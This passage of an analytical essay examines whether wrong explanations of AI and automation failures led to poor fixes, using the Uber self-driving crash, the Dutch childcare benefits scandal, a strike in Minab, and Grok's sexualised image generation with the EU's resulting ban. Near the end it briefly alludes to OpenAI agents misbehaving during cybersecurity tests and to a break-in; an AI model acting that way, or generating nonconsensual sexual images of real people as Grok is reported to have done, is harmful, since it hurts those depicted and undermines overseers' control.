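The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided a collision in 17 of them. This is strong evidence that disabling the braking was also a but-for cause of the crash.

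If only Vasquez was at fault, the fix is to punish her or choose better operators. Given the NTSB's findings, the car and the company also needed to change. Uber made many of these changes. It went back to putting two people in each test car, which it had stopped doing the autumn before the crash. It also monitored their attention and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber sold its self-driving business less than three years after the crash, so there is little evidence of how well these changes worked.

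Prosecutors followed the narrower account. In March 2019 they decided not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. But the NTSB had published its fuller account before the indictment, and this did not change who faced charges, perhaps because it is easier to prove that one person was negligent than that a company committed a crime.

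The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require companies to submit safety assessments of their self-driving cars. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary, although it began requiring crash reports in 2021. Public anger at Vasquez, the operator, may have reduced the pressure for stricter rules, but NHTSA already preferred voluntary guidance before the crash.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

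Between the mid-2000s and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments. Outside the Netherlands, people often describe this as an algorithm scandal. From 2013, the authority did use a model to score applications for risk, and lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explained that officials who reviewed the high-risk cases were not told why the model had selected those cases.

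A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 spread the blame more widely, to ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove paying a €200 share of the childcare costs might have to return all of it. The highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. In one of the best-known groups of cases, a team of officials targeted families because they used a particular childminding agency, so the suspicion did not depend on a risk score.

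The algorithm and the repayment rule caused overlapping but different harms. Removing the algorithm would have spared some foreign parents an unfair investigation, but anyone investigated for another reason would still have faced financial ruin over a small mistake. Softening the repayment rule would have reduced the debts without ending the discrimination. Another government that knew only about the algorithm might pass a law on AI and keep its own equally harsh repayment rule.

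The Dutch government did not make that mistake. In 2020, parliament changed the law to allow smaller repayments and hardship relief, and the tax authority stopped using the model. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government later offered victims at least €30,000 each, launched a public register of algorithms and gave the data protection authority a new role in supervising them. Many families waited years for a decision on compensation because officials had to review a very large number of individual cases, not because they had blamed the wrong cause.

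### A strike with no settled cause

Some people partly blamed an AI model for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Blaming the model suggests improving it or banning its military use, but if the error came from old intelligence or hurried human checks, the military could remove the model and still hit the wrong building next time. No public investigation appears to have established what the model contributed to the choice of target, so nobody can yet tell whether blaming it was a misattribution.

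### Grok's images and the EU ban

After a scandal over images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, lawmakers seem to have chosen a fix that matched the cause. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to show women in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

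Musk held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Making that content required users' requests, but it also required xAI's decision to offer image generation and editing on X without adequate safeguards. The company could have done more from the start, since in January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

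Musk's account implied that users should be punished. EU lawmakers instead added a ban to the AI Act that covers both providers and deployers. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits providers from selling AI systems that are designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that lack reasonable measures to prevent such use. It also prohibits deployers from using AI systems to make this material.

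These tests match what each party controls quite closely. The provider can build safeguards, so it must do so even if it never intended the abuse, while the deployer can't rebuild the model, so its liability depends on how it uses the model. One gap is that the Act does not treat private users of AI as deployers, so most of the users who sent Grok these requests would fall outside the ban and be left to criminal law.

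The cause was unusually easy to see, even without a company's logs, because users typed many of their requests in public and Grok posted the images underneath. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, only OpenAI had the evidence about training.

Good evidence was one of several reasons for the ban. The EU was already negotiating changes to the AI Act when the scandal broke, so lawmakers could add a clause without starting a new law. The images also outraged people across the political spectrum. It is too early to know whether the ban works, and its effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as "reasonable measures". If such images become rarer, part of the reason may be the investigation of Grok that the Commission opened in January under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

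### Other explanations for poor policy

In these cases, better accounts of the failures only sometimes led to better policy, which suggests that mistaken accounts were not the main cause of bad policy. The Dutch inquiry helped bring about compensation and reform. After the NTSB's report, however, prosecutors still charged Vasquez, and the federal agency still did not require safety assessments.

A company can choose a poor fix because of cost, even when it understands what caused the failure. OpenAI says its new safeguards have come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Before the break-in, the same costs would have given managers a reason to leave internal tests less protected, even if they understood the risk. Speed could also explain a poor fix. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests three days after the July outage, which left little time to study why the agents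 had behaved as they did.

Governments also tend to use the powers they have. The Commission can investigate whether OpenAI assessed its risks properly, so it is preparing to do that. It can't order the company to change which behaviors its training rewards without first establishing that the Act applies.

Lobbying is harder to detect from outside. The EU withdrew its AI liability proposal to simplify the law and help companies compete, and the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please US President Donald Trump, as Stanciuc reports. The second explanation is an opponent's accusation, and neither involves a mistake about what causes AI failures.

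Of these five cases, only OpenAI's failed repair comes close to supporting a firm causal claim. OpenAI acted on a partial diagnosis, left another cause in place, and had a worse failure within a week. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI's own report and concerns an engineering repair rather than a public policy. In the Uber and Dutch cases, investigators established many of the causes, but nobody can observe what governments would have done if the first accounts had been right. The response to the Grok scandal is too recent to judge, and the cause of the Minab strike is not settled.

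Five famous cases are also a poor sample. Failures become famous partly because people argue about who was to blame, while a hospital that misdiagnoses a software fault and buys the wrong training course may never make the news. A better study would start with all the incidents in a regulator's files whose causes investigators later established. It would then compare how often the same kind of failure happened again when the first explanation was right and when it was wrong.
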